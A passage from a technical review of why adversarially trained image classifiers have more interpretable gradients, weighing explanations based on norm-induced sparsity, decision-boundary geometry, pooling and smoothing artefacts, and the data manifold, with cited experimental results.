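The limit is also far off, even with a million training examples. At that size, the schedule above gives ε = 0.01, but log(n)^(3/2)/(ε√n), which should approach zero, is still about 5. The proof covers neither deep networks nor more than two classes, and it assumes that training finds the best possible weights. It also requires weight decay to shrink in step with the budget, whereas Lunk and colleagues kept weight decay fixed in their experiments with deep networks.

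Those experiments are better evidence than the theorem that the effect occurs in practice. To measure sparsity, they used the Hoyer index,

(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

where d is the number of entries. It is 1 if a single entry is non-zero and 0 if all entries have the same size, and multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't affect it. This matters because adversarial training makes gradients smaller, and simply counting the entries below a threshold would make any small gradient look sparse.

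In two-layer networks with 4,096 hidden units trained to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, the gradient's Hoyer index, a measure of sparsity, was about 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. It was 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training on the objective in the theorem. In deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, sparsity increased with the maximum-norm perturbation budget, and even budgets small enough to leave accuracy almost unchanged had an effect. Most gradient entries were very small, but hardly any were exactly zero.

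The researchers also trained deep networks on CIFAR-10 against Euclidean attacks. Accuracy under attack changed as expected, but the Hoyer index didn't rise and even fell as the attack budget grew. In a two-dimensional toy problem, maximum-norm training produced class boundaries partly parallel to the axes, where only one entry of the gradient is non-zero, while Euclidean training produced roughly diagonal ones. The dual-norm rule predicts both results.

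A gradient may not need to be sparse to be legible. The robust network that Tsipras and colleagues used to turn one animal into another was trained against Euclidean attacks, so the theory gives no reason to expect its gradient to be sparse. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, describes earlier work with a similar finding that networks trained against Euclidean attacks were better at emphasising important features, while those trained against maximum-norm attacks were better at picking out unimportant ones.

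### Distance from the decision boundary

Another group of explanations starts from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. A classifier is robust at an image if the nearest boundary is far away. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, relate this distance to how much the gradient resembles the image. They measure the resemblance by

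alignment(x) = |x·∇f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

For a linear classifier f(x) = w·x, the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, which is also the alignment between x and the gradient w. An image can therefore be far from the boundary only if the weights look like the image. In a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its input), doubling the image doubles every logit, which implies that each logit equals x·∇f(x). The distance estimated from the gradient therefore equals the alignment when both are computed for the difference between the logits of the top class and its nearest rival. Bias terms add a remainder that breaks this equality.

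To see how much the remainder matters, Etmann and colleagues used gradient penalties of different strengths to train 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tune a series of ResNet-50s on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose steadily with the median distance to the boundary. The networks also became more like the linear case, as the share of the score difference that comes from x·∇f grew from about 40% to almost 100%. On MNIST, alignment rose at first and then levelled off as the remainder grew.

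For individual images, the relationship held on MNIST, where images further from the boundary had better-aligned gradients, but on ImageNet there was no visible correlation within any network. The median of x·∇f(x), with the gradient scaled to length 1, was also close to zero on ImageNet, so the gradient pointed away from the photograph about as often as towards it. Alignment rose because the values spread further from zero in both directions. This is a much weaker effect than gradients coming to resemble the photographs.

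Alignment is an imperfect measure of legibility. Etmann and colleagues note that it depends on how pixels are coded and that relevance assigned to the black areas of a digit image does not raise it. A gradient that copied the whole photograph, including the background, would get the highest possible score without showing what the classifier uses.

*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) compares the gradient with the classifier's decision boundary instead of the image. The "normal" in the title is the direction perpendicular to the boundary at the point nearest the input, which is the shortest way to change the classifier's answer. The gradient of a linear classifier always points along this normal, but in a deep network the gradient can change between the input and the boundary. If it changes by at most λ per unit of distance,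 the gradient at the input differs from the gradient at the boundary by at most λ times the distance between them. This bound follows directly from the definition of λ, so the informative part of the paper is its measurements.

One study compared standard ResNet-50s with ones trained against Euclidean attacks, using budgets of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. The Euclidean distance between the two gradients depends heavily on their size, and robust training makes them smaller. Slides from a conference talk by Wang and colleagues also report the cosine distance, which depends only on direction.

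| | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, robust | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean difference between the gradients | 59.9 | 1.23 | 8.48 | 0.41 |
| Cosine distance between the gradients | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Average distance from image to boundary | 0.12 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 2.62 |

On CIFAR-10, a cosine distance of 0.44 corresponds to an angle of about 56 degrees, and 0.05 to about 18 degrees. The robust network's gradient therefore turns much less between the input and the boundary, even though the boundary is nine times as far away. The difference is smaller on ImageNet, where the angles are roughly 44 and 30 degrees. The ImageNet result is also less certain, because the search for the boundary succeeded for only about three-quarters of the images.

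So a robust network's gradient is a better guide to how the network's answer could change. Wang and colleagues conclude that this is why it looks more interpretable, but their test on 1,500 ImageNet photographs suggests otherwise. They measured how much of the positive attribution fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object. If gradients were more interpretable because they matched the direction to the decision boundary, taking the gradient at the boundary itself should help in a standard network, where the two directions differ most.

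| Share of positive attribution inside the box | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the image | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Gradient at the nearest boundary | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients from the boundary to the image | 0.54 | 0.74 |

It made no difference. Robust training improved both gradients equally, so it changed the boundary itself and not only how well the gradient matches it. Wang and colleagues respond that one piece of the boundary is too little and that an explanation should combine many nearby pieces, as the method in the last row does. That method improved the standard network's score only to about the level of SmoothGrad (0.55), which is still below the robust network's raw gradient.

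### Smoothness is not enough

Helland and VanHoudnos take this difference in boundaries into account when they interpret the first-order objective. In their reading, the ordinary loss places the decision boundary between the classes, and the gradient penalty smooths the function around the data. They argue that these two effects together are enough for people to recognise objects in adversarial perturbations.

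In one experiment, researchers trained the same ResNet-18 in eight ways on CIFAR-10. They then started from random noise and followed each network's gradient towards a chosen class for 2,048 steps, with no limit on how much the image could change in total. They judged the resulting images by eye, as in most work in this area.

The standard network's images stayed close to noise. Distillation produced more recognisable patterns, but they were rarely clear enough to identify the class. Networks trained with a direct penalty on the gradient gave recognisable parts of objects, such as tyres, a ship's mast and something like antlers. One-step and multi-step adversarial training gave the most recognisable objects.

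The experiments also included TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that keeps the ordinary loss on clean images and adds a penalty on how far an attack can change the output. With the usual penalty strength, TRADES gave the most robust network but less recognisable images than the other two kinds of adversarial training. With an extremely strong penalty, the network called every image a ship. That network is perfectly smooth and robust, but its gradient is almost zero and meaningless.

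The all-ship network shows that smoothness alone is not enough for recognisable images, but the claim that smoothness and orientation together are enough is harder to accept. Distillation smooths the network, and the distilled network is accurate, so its boundary must lie roughly between the classes. Its images should then have been recognisable, but they were not. Helland and VanHoudnos reply that its boundary was not "adversarially" oriented, because the original network had only ordinary training. In their derivation, however, orientation comes from the ordinary loss, which that network also minimised. "Adversarially" must therefore refer to some effect of adversarial training that the derivation leaves out.

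### Choosing the norm

If the attacker's norm determines the penalty, researchers can choose an attack to get the kind of gradient they want. Gong and colleagues did this with an EfficientNet, a compact image classifier, on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One of their attacks limits the change to each patch of the image, which should produce a gradient with a few connected regions. Another corresponds to the elastic net penalty, which adds the sum of the gradient's squared entries to the sum of their absolute values and is supposed to make the sparsity pattern more stable.

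The DiffROAR score compares a classifier's accuracy after retraining on images without the pixels that the gradient ranks highest with its accuracy after retraining on images without the lowest-ranked pixels. A higher score means that the top-ranked pixels contained more information about the class.

| Training | Gini index (%) | DiffROAR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5 | 1.81 | 89.0 |
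| Maximum norm, ε = 0.01 | 56.7 | 2.95 | 90.5 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.05 | 62.0 | 2.12 | 84.1 |
| Maximum norm, ε = 0.10 | 65.5 | 1.97 | 78.9 |
| Patches, ε = 0.10 | 50.1 | 2.57 | 86.8 |
| Patches, ε = 1.00 | 52.7 | 0.40 | 83.8 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = 0.01, ε₂ = 0.05 | 57.4 | 3.24 | 87.7 |

As the theory predicts, maximum-norm training gave the sparsest gradients, and they became sparser as the budget grew. But DiffROAR peaked at the smallest budget and then fell nearly back to the standard network's level, so beyond a certain point, more sparsity does not make gradients more informative.

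Gong and colleagues also tried training on images with random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations. The resulting maps were less noisy than those from standard training but looked much worse than those from adversarial training. Random noise raises the loss about as often as it lowers it, so its first-order effects average out to zero and its effect on training is of order σ² instead of ε. The comparison used only a few example images, but it supports the view that perturbing images in the worst-case direction matters. It also suggests that averaging the gradient, more than training on noisy images, may explain much of the result of the randomized-smoothing experiment by Kaur, Cohen and Lipton.

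The first-order theory has difficulty explaining a further control. When Gong and colleagues added the gradient penalty directly to the loss, without any attack, the maps had no clear structure. If adversarial training were only this penalty, the two methods should have given similar maps. Gong and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of optimising the penalty. This is plausible, since Ross and Doshi-Velez, and Etmann and colleagues, got clearer maps from a squared penalty. But in Helland and VanHoudnos's experiment, networks trained with direct penalties also gave less recognisable images than adversarially trained ones. Real attacks are computed using the loss at a distance from the image, where the linear approximation fails, and this may well contribute to legibility.

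Gong and colleagues reported that training with one-step attacks produced maps that looked no worse than those from multi-step attacks, and Helland and VanHoudnos also got recognisable objects from one-step training. The use of a one-step attack therefore does not by itself explain why Ross and Doshi-Velez saw so little improvement from adversarial training. Their large perturbation budget may have mattered more. On MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation with an L2 norm of 8.4, and a single step of that size may be far from the worst case.

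### Why the object?

None of the penalties in the dual-norm table can by itself explain why a gradient traces a dog. Randomly shuffling such a gradient's entries among the pixels changes neither the sum of their absolute values nor the Euclidean length. The patch penalty does depend on which pixels are neighbours, but it penalizes a connected blob in the sky no more than one on the dog.

The location must therefore come from the data, through the ordinary loss. In a linear model, a pixel keeps its weight if its strength exceeds the budget. With centred digits, that favours the places where a stroke distinguishes one digit from another. In photographs, a dog can be anywhere and in any pose, so hardly any single pixel is much use for identifying the class. A network has to build its own detectors, and no result for one-layer or two-layer networks shows which detectors survive the penalty. Accounts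 based on the distribution of natural images are attempts to fill this gap.

Gong and colleagues directly tested whether a norm penalty draws gradients towards what people look at. They used photographs of 200 kinds of birds, along with other researchers' records of where experts looked while identifying them. They measured the overlap between the 5% of pixels with the largest gradients and the 5% that the experts looked at most. The overlap was 33.4% after standard training and between 31.8% and 34.2% after Euclidean adversarial training at four strengths.

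The overlap rose only when the penalty included the experts' gaze and penalised sensitivity more heavily at pixels they had ignored. At the highest strength, overlap reached 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. A gradient with low overlap can still be legible, since the experts tended to look at the head and a gradient that traces the whole bird is easy to recognise. But the plain penalty didn't teach the network which part of the bird mattered to people.

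## The case that the noise comes from the explanation method and the architecture

A standard classifier can recognise dogs in photographs it has never seen, so its weights must contain a lot of information about what dogs look like. Some researchers therefore attribute the noise to the raw gradient rather than the network. The gradient measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to each pixel value on its own, but the 150,528 values in a 224-by-224 colour image never change one at a time in real photographs. On this view, a better explanation method would produce legible results from the same network without retraining.

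The simplest evidence comes from methods that never compute a gradient. RISE, for example, covers random parts of an image, records the class probability, and repeats this thousands of times. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) compared such methods with gradient-based ones on a ResNet50 with ordinary ImageNet training. They scored each method's importance maps using two tests. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image, starting with those the map ranks most important, and deletion removes them from the photograph in the same order. A good map makes the class probability rise quickly under insertion and fall quickly under deletion, so the score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

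RISE scored 0.41 and the raw gradient 0.18, but RISE took 626 seconds to explain 100 images and the gradient took 0.78 seconds. Both methods explained the same network, so the difference in scores must come from the method. Muzellec and colleagues point out, however, that methods that cover pixels, like RISE, resemble the test itself, so the scores may overstate RISE's advantage.

### Pooling and checkerboards

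To find out why the gradient-based maps did worse, Muzellec and colleagues used a Fourier transform to split the maps into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. Averaged over 1,000 images, the gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies, and this extra power came from the raw gradient.

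Much of this power came from max-pooling, a layer that shrinks an image by keeping only the largest value in each small block. For a block with the values 3, 5, 1 and 2, max-pooling outputs 5, and the backward pass gives the whole gradient to the 5 and zero to the other three values. Average-pooling outputs 2.75 and gives each value a quarter of the gradient. Across a whole image, max-pooling leaves isolated gradient spikes among zeros, which look like a checkerboard. Layers with a stride above 1, which skip positions as they move across the image, can have a similar effect.

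In the backward pass through the ResNet50, high-frequency power jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern doesn't depend on training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling clearly reduced this power. Muzellec and colleagues got similar results with VGG16, an older convolutional network, where cutting the stride of the pooling layers to 1 also reduced high-frequency power.

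These experiments are clearer evidence that downsampling in general causes the noise than that max-pooling in particular does. The modified ResNet50 also used average-pooling instead of strided convolutions, and some high-frequency power still remained. The jumps are hard to interpret because the image changes size at every pooling layer and the frequency measure isn't comparable across sizes. Comparing different networks at the same layer avoids this problem.

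Pooling also can't explain why robust models have cleaner gradients, because the robust ResNet-50s that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images contain the same kinds of downsampling layers as standard ones. Robust training must therefore counteract the checkerboard. In the trained VGG16, the layers between the pooling layers smoothed the gradient again, so learned filters can undo part of the pattern. Robust training may strengthen this smoothing.

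It is also debatable whether the checkerboard is an artefact. In the example, a tiny change to the 3 has no effect on the output, so zero is the correct derivative. But the gradient is misleading for larger changes, because raising the 3 to 7 would raise the output from 5 to 7.

### Filtering the gradient

If the high frequencies are useless, removing them should improve the maps. Muzellec and colleagues propose FORGrad, which removes all spatial frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before computing the map. For each combination of network and explanation method, they chose the cut-off with the best insertion-deletion score, then tested it on 1,280 other images.

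| Method | ResNet50 | ResNet50, filtered | Vision transformer | Vision transformer, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| RISE (no gradient) | 0.41 | – | 0.18 | – |

On the ResNet50, filtering raised the raw gradient's score by more than half and brought SmoothGrad close to RISE. But some of the gains depend on how the test removes pixels. When Muzellec and colleagues replaced removed pixels with random noise instead of a constant, SmoothGrad's gain fell from 0.14 to 0.03, and Integrated Gradients' gain fell from 0.07 to 0.01. The raw gradient still gained about 0.1. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, filtering lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.11 to 0.07.

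In an independent test, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) found smaller improvements. Filtering raised the raw gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and Integrated Gradients' score from 0.374 to 0.407. The paper labels these as ResNet50 results, but the unfiltered scores equal its averages over four networks, one of them a vision transformer. The gains may therefore be averages too, which would partly explain why they are smaller.

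Muzellec and colleagues also argue that the deleted frequencies contain no useful information. They used the gradient to predict the output after a small change to the image, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + δ·∇f(x). Predictions from the filtered gradient were almost as accurate as those from the full one. Predictions were much less accurate when they replaced the gradient with zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise.

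How well the filtered gradient predicts the effect of a change δ to the image depends on the direction of δ. The full gradient is the sum of a smooth part and a high-frequency part, g = g_low + g_high. Filtering removes g_high, so the prediction omits δ·g_high, which is zero when δ is smooth. For an adversarial change along the gradient, δ = ηg, the omitted term is η‖g_high‖², which is most of the predicted effect if most of the gradient is high-frequency. An attack can therefore rely on the deleted frequencies even if they are irrelevant to ordinary variation between photographs.

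### Noise without pooling

Vision transformers are a good test of the pooling explanation because they have no max-pooling. They cut the image into patches and turn each patch into a vector with a single linear layer. If max-pooling were the main cause of noise, vision transformers should have much cleaner raw gradients.

By one measure, the raw gradients of vision transformers are only slightly cleaner than those of convolutional networks. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the average spatial frequency of raw gradients on ImageNet as 0.263 for a ResNet50 and 0.222 for a vision transformer, in their units. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) also describes the raw gradients of both kinds of network as noisy. FORGrad raised a vision transformer's raw-gradient score by only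 0.01, and Muzellec and colleagues suggest that some other process may be involved in transformers.

Noisy maps can also score well. Møller and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients had the second-highest score (0.456) of the methods they tested on a vision transformer, although they thought its maps were of limited use to people. So max-pooling probably explains some of the noise in convolutional networks, but the noise in transformers needs another explanation.

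### Differentiation amplifies small fluctuations

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) offers an explanation of the noise that applies to any architecture. In the paper, frequency means how fast the output fluctuates as pixel values change, not how fast an explanation map varies across the image. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so differentiation multiplies the amplitude of each fluctuation by its frequency.

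Suppose the output depends on the brightness x of one pixel, between 0 and 1, as

f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(500x)

The wobble never changes the output by more than 0.01, but the derivative is 1 + 5·cos(500x), which swings between −4 and 6 and has the wrong sign at about 44% of points. The raw gradient would therefore show mostly the wobble.

Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise added to the input, by contrast, multiplies a fluctuation of frequency ω by exp(−σ²ω²/2), where σ is the noise's standard deviation. With σ = 0.1, this removes the wobble almost completely and leaves the correct overall slope of 1. SmoothGrad approximates this average, and with 50 noisy copies an error of about 0.5 would typically remain.

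*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) follows Smilkov and colleagues in treating such fluctuations as meaningless and averaging them away. But the result depends on the noise level, σ. Differentiation suppresses slow fluctuations and averaging suppresses fast ones, so the map mainly shows a band of frequencies in between, centred on ω = 1/σ for SmoothGrad. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that a variant of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients can give contradictory explanations when σ changes. A user who adjusts σ until the map looks sensible may be choosing the map that fits their expectations.

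Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues connect these fluctuations with visible noise. They argue that when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, a network whose output has more fast fluctuations also has a gradient with more high spatial frequencies. To test this, they trained convolutional networks with a smooth replacement for ReLU,

SoftPlus(x) = ln(1 + e^(βx))/β

A small β rounds off ReLU's sharp corner, and a very large β restores it. On Imagenette, the average spatial frequency of the raw gradient was 0.390 with ReLU and 0.202 with β = 0.9. SmoothGrad lowered the ReLU network's average only to 0.286. Changing the architecture thus reduced the noise more than changing the explanation method did, without adversarial training.

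This supports blaming the architecture, but not blaming the explanation method. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues regard the high frequencies as something the ReLU network really relies on, so smoothing them away makes an explanation less faithful. They define the *explanation gap* as the total squared difference between the gradient of the original function f and that of the smoother function f̃ that a method implicitly explains:

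∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

The raw gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so this measure can't show whether the raw gradient is a good explanation. It would also give a perfect score to the derivative of the wobbly function above, even though that derivative often mispredicts the effect of any change large enough to notice. The estimate used in practice compares the average frequencies of the two maps, which can miss large differences. Integrated Gradients averages over a whole path of images, yet its estimated gap on the ReLU network was only 0.007, compared with 0.104 for SmoothGrad.

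### Drawing with an ordinary model

The most striking evidence for hidden legible information comes from generating images. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) found that adversarial perturbations built by adding up perturbations at different resolutions looked recognisable instead of noisy. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) developed this into a way to generate images with CLIP, a model trained to turn an image and its caption into vectors of 512 numbers that point in similar directions. The CLIP models they used had no robust training, and earlier work by Fort had shown that small pixel changes can fool CLIP.

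The method works as follows:

1. CLIP turns a prompt, such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", into a vector u.
2. The program represents the image as a sum of components P_r with r × r pixels each, from 1 × 1 up to 224 × 224. It enlarges them all to full size and adds them: I = ½ + ½·tanh(Σᵣ resize₂₂₄(P_r)). The tanh function keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1.
3. It makes 32 copies of the image, shifts each by up to 56 pixels in a random direction and adds random noise.
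4. Three CLIP models compute a vector for every copy. The program adjusts all the components at once to bring these vectors closer to u, and repeats the process for 100 steps.

If fᵢ is the i-th CLIP model and Aⱼ the j-th random shift and noise, the objective is

max over all P_r of the average over i and j of cos(fᵢ(Aⱼ(I)), u)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The sum of resolutions matters because one value in a coarse component controls many pixels, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. Suppose it controls a block of 256 pixels, each with a gradient of size 0.01. If all the signs agree, the sum is 2.56, but if the signs are random, it is typically about 0.16. A gradient with the same sign across the block moves the coarse component about 16 times as far as noise does. The method still uses the pixel gradient of the original models, but it gives much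 more weight to the smooth part.

Fort and Whitaker tested the method's components by removing them. When they optimised the pixels directly, the result was noise. Adding the random shifts, the noise and the three-model ensemble produced some structure but no coherent picture. Only the complete method, with the sum of resolutions, gave a natural-looking image. It also produced recognisable images of volcanoes, national flags and winter nights in Cambridge.

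A single CLIP model was enough, although some models worked badly for no obvious reason. Fort and Whitaker also steered the images away from the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because CLIP models otherwise tended to spell out the prompt in the picture. Their evidence is example pictures, without human ratings. Still, a model that can guide the drawing of an Icelandic volcano must contain information about what one looks like, even if its raw pixel gradient looks like noise.

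### SmoothGrad explains a smoother network

The main reply to all this is that a method that gives a clearer picture may be explaining a different model. For SmoothGrad, this follows in one line. Take any noise samples g₁ to gₙ. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

(1/n)·Σₖ ∇f(x + gₖ) = ∇[(1/n)·Σₖ f(x + gₖ)]

The left side is the SmoothGrad map of the network f. The right side is the ordinary gradient of another network, which runs f on n noisy copies of the image and averages the outputs. As n grows, that network approaches

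f_σ(x) = E[f(x + δ)], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

This is the soft version of randomized smoothing. SmoothGrad therefore explains f_σ exactly, apart from sampling error, and f only approximately.

The smoothed network is also more robust. Integration by parts gives another formula for its gradient:

∇f_σ(x) = E[δ·f(x + δ)]/σ²

If f is a class probability, it lies between 0 and 1, so the length of this gradient is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ. With σ = 0.5, changing the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.1 can change the smoothed probability by at most 0.08. The original network has no such guarantee. SmoothGrad's clearer maps are therefore what one would expect if legible gradients are a property of robust models.

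According to *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024), more smoothing makes maps more stable when the training data change but takes them further from the original gradient. A map that stays the same across many training runs may therefore be a better guide to what such networks have in common than to what is particular to the one in use. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) proposes replacing a network with a smoother surrogate to reduce checkerboard noise in its hidden layers. Because people would then use the surrogate instead of the original network, the paper requires it to match the original's accuracy.

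How serious the objection is depends on how much the two functions differ. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) gives an example in which the smoothed gradient is the better explanation. The example is a function of two numbers, a and b, whose output is always within 0.5 of their average. In any small region, though, the output depends on only one of them, and which one alternates as a and b move apart. At a = 20 and b = 11.9, the output is 16 and the gradient is (1, 0), which suggests that b has no effect. But raising b to 15.9 while a stays at 20 raises the output to 18, and at b = 12.1 the gradient is (0, 1). Averaging the gradient over a large region gives roughly (0.5, 0.5), which describes these larger changes much better.

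The gradient of f_σ can be a good explanation of f if the two functions give nearly the same outputs on the images of interest. Anyone can check whether they do by running the network on noisy copies of each image and comparing the average output with the output for the original image. If the outputs differ, the clearer map explains f only partially at best.

The reply doesn't apply to filtering in the same way. If P is a filter that keeps only low spatial frequencies, the filtered gradient P∇f(x) is the exact gradient, at z = x, of

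h(z) = f(x + P(z − x))

FORGrad explains the original network's response to smooth changes in the image, rather than to all changes. Direct Ascent Synthesis also leaves the network unchanged and only changes how the image is represented, by writing it as a sum of components at different resolutions.

But Direct Ascent Synthesis also averages over noise, random shifts and usually three models, and the identity for SmoothGrad applies to these averages too. In effect, the method follows the gradient of an averaged model, which is probably more robust than its parts. The ablation shows that the averaging isn't enough without the sum of resolutions, and Fort and Whitaker say that the sum isn't enough without the shifts and noise. Their pictures show that ordinary models contain legible information, but they don't show that this information is legible in a single unaveraged gradient.

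### Does the image prior supply the picture?

Another objection is that the sum of resolutions acts as a *prior*, a built-in assumption about what images look like. It favours broad shapes over fine noise, so it might make almost any model's output look natural. Fort and Whitaker report that the power spectrum of their images falls with frequency, as in real photographs. This is weak evidence about CLIP, because adding up coarse components favours that spectrum whatever the model has learned.

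The subject of the picture has to come from the model, though, rather than from the prior. The same sum of resolutions produces a volcano for one prompt and a Swiss flag for another, and it contains no information about either.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They used the same sum of resolutions with two models that process both images and text, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3. For each concept, they optimised an image until its internal representation at a chosen layer resembled that of the word. They then gave GPT-5 the image and a category such as "animal", and asked it to name what the image showed.

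For Gemma 3, more than 50% of the animals were recognisable from layer 1 and about 40% from layer 10, but almost none from layers 15 and 20, and about 25% from layer 25. Layers 10 to 25 all used the same optimisation settings, so neither the settings nor the prior can explain the drop after layer 10. InternVL 3 had no such drop. Legibility depended on the model and the layer even when the prior stayed the same.

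Another AI model judged the images in this experiment, and Wybitul and colleagues say that people wouldn't easily recognise many of them. Some contained written words instead of a picture of the concept. The low scores in Gemma's middle layers may also reflect a poor optimisation target. At those layers, the representations of the words "apple" and "orange" were closer to those of white noise than to those of photographs of the fruit.

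So a weaker form of the objection still holds. Many images can satisfy the same model, some natural and some that look like noise, and the prior selects the natural ones. Fort and Whitaker accept that both kinds are predictive of the model's representation. A recognisable image of a volcano shows that the model responds to volcanoes, but not how much it also responds to patterns the prior excluded.

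### Separating the model from the method

An experiment that varied the training and the method independently could separate these explanations. Researchers would train three networks with the same architecture on the same photographs, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training and one with randomly shuffled labels. They would then generate images from each network with and without the sum of resolutions, and with and without averaging over noise and shifts. People who didn't know which network had produced an image would try to name its class.

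The network trained on shuffled labels would test the prior, since it would have learned nothing consistent about what each class looks like. If people saw convincing objects in its images as often as in the others, those objects would be coming from the prior. If the sum of resolutions alone made the standard network's images as recognisable as the robust network's, the noise would be coming from the raw gradient. If the standard network's images became that recognisable only with averaging, their legibility would be a property of the averaged model.

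Researchers could also test whether the noise matters to the original network by splitting its gradient into the smooth part and the remainder, changing photographs by the same Euclidean distance along each, and comparing the effects on the output. If the remainder had little effect at any realistic distance, it would be reasonable to call it an artefact. If it changed the output at least as much as the smooth part, a map without it would leave out something the network responds to.

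Existing experiments cover only parts of this design. Santurkar and colleagues generated images from robust classifiers without a sum of resolutions, while Fort and Whitaker used a sum of resolutions but only with standard models. For saliency maps, the localisation test by Wang and colleagues comes closest to the full design. SmoothGrad closed about three-fifths of the gap between the standard network's raw gradient and the robust network's, but it explained a smoothed version of the standard network.

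## The case that legible gradients come from fitting the data distribution

Robust training and averaging over noise both make gradients more legible, so they may work through a common property. On the third account, that property is how closely the network's behaviour follows the distribution of real images. Robust training is then one way to make it follow that distribution more closely, and the noise in a standard network's gradient lies in directions that the training data did not cover.

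### Data on a line

Suppose each input has two numbers and the second is always zero, so all the data lie on a horizontal line. The label is the sign of the first number. A linear model with weights (1, 5) gives the input (x, 0) a score of x, so it is always right. But its gradient is (1, 5), which has a squared length of 1² + 5² = 26, and 25/26 of that comes from the component perpendicular to the line, a direction in which the data never vary.

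Ordinary training can't correct this, because every step changes each weight of a linear model in proportion to its input value. The second input value is always zero, so the second weight keeps its initial value. An attacker can exploit that weight. The shortest route from (1, 0) to the decision boundary has a length of only 1/√26, or about 0.2, and almost all of that movement is off the line.

If we now add a penalty of λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the loss, w₂ goes to zero. For a linear model, this penalty is the same as the gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez. Shrinking w₁ makes correct predictions less confident, which raises the original loss, but shrinking w₂ doesn't change the predictions. The gradient then points along the line, the boundary is at a distance of 1 from (1, 0), and the model still classifies every input correctly. More generally, according to *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned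 Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023), such a penalty makes the weights of a linear model a weighted sum of the training inputs, so if the data lie in a flat subspace, the gradient does too.

The line represents the data manifold, the thin set of real images within the space of all possible pixel values. At any image, a few directions of small change lead to other realistic images, such as one with a slightly thicker pen stroke. These directions make up the tangent space. All other directions lead off the manifold, and random pixel noise lies almost entirely along them.

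### How much of a real gradient is off the manifold

Nobody knows the exact manifold of natural images, so researchers estimate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Beomsu Kim, Junghoon Seo and Taegyun Jeon used each network's loss gradient to alter test images by a Euclidean distance of up to 12, then measured how far each altered image was from its reconstruction. On handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, attacks on adversarially trained networks left images closer to the estimated manifold than attacks on standard networks did. The images were closer still when adversarial training had allowed larger perturbations.

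Kim, Seo and Jeon conjecture that standard networks have tilted decision boundaries. A boundary can separate two classes perfectly and still lean along directions in which the data hardly vary, as the (1, 5) model's does. In a toy problem with two long, thin clouds of points, standard training produced a tilted boundary and adversarial training straightened it. However, the distance measure is imperfect because autoencoders tend to reconstruct smooth images better than noisy ones, so a short distance may only mean that the altered image was smooth.

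Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, avoided the problem of the unknown manifold by generating images of digits from ten-number codes. Each image has 1,024 pixels, but the manifold has ten dimensions, and its tangent space can be computed directly from the generator. They divided the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space by the gradient's full length. A random direction would score about √(10/1024), or 0.1. The average was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. That is a large improvement, but a gradient that scores 0.68 still has just over half of its squared length outside the tangent space.

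SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input also generally scored higher than the raw gradient, as expected if explanation methods and robust training improve the same property. During standard training, the score started no better than random, rose quickly, and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevented the decline.

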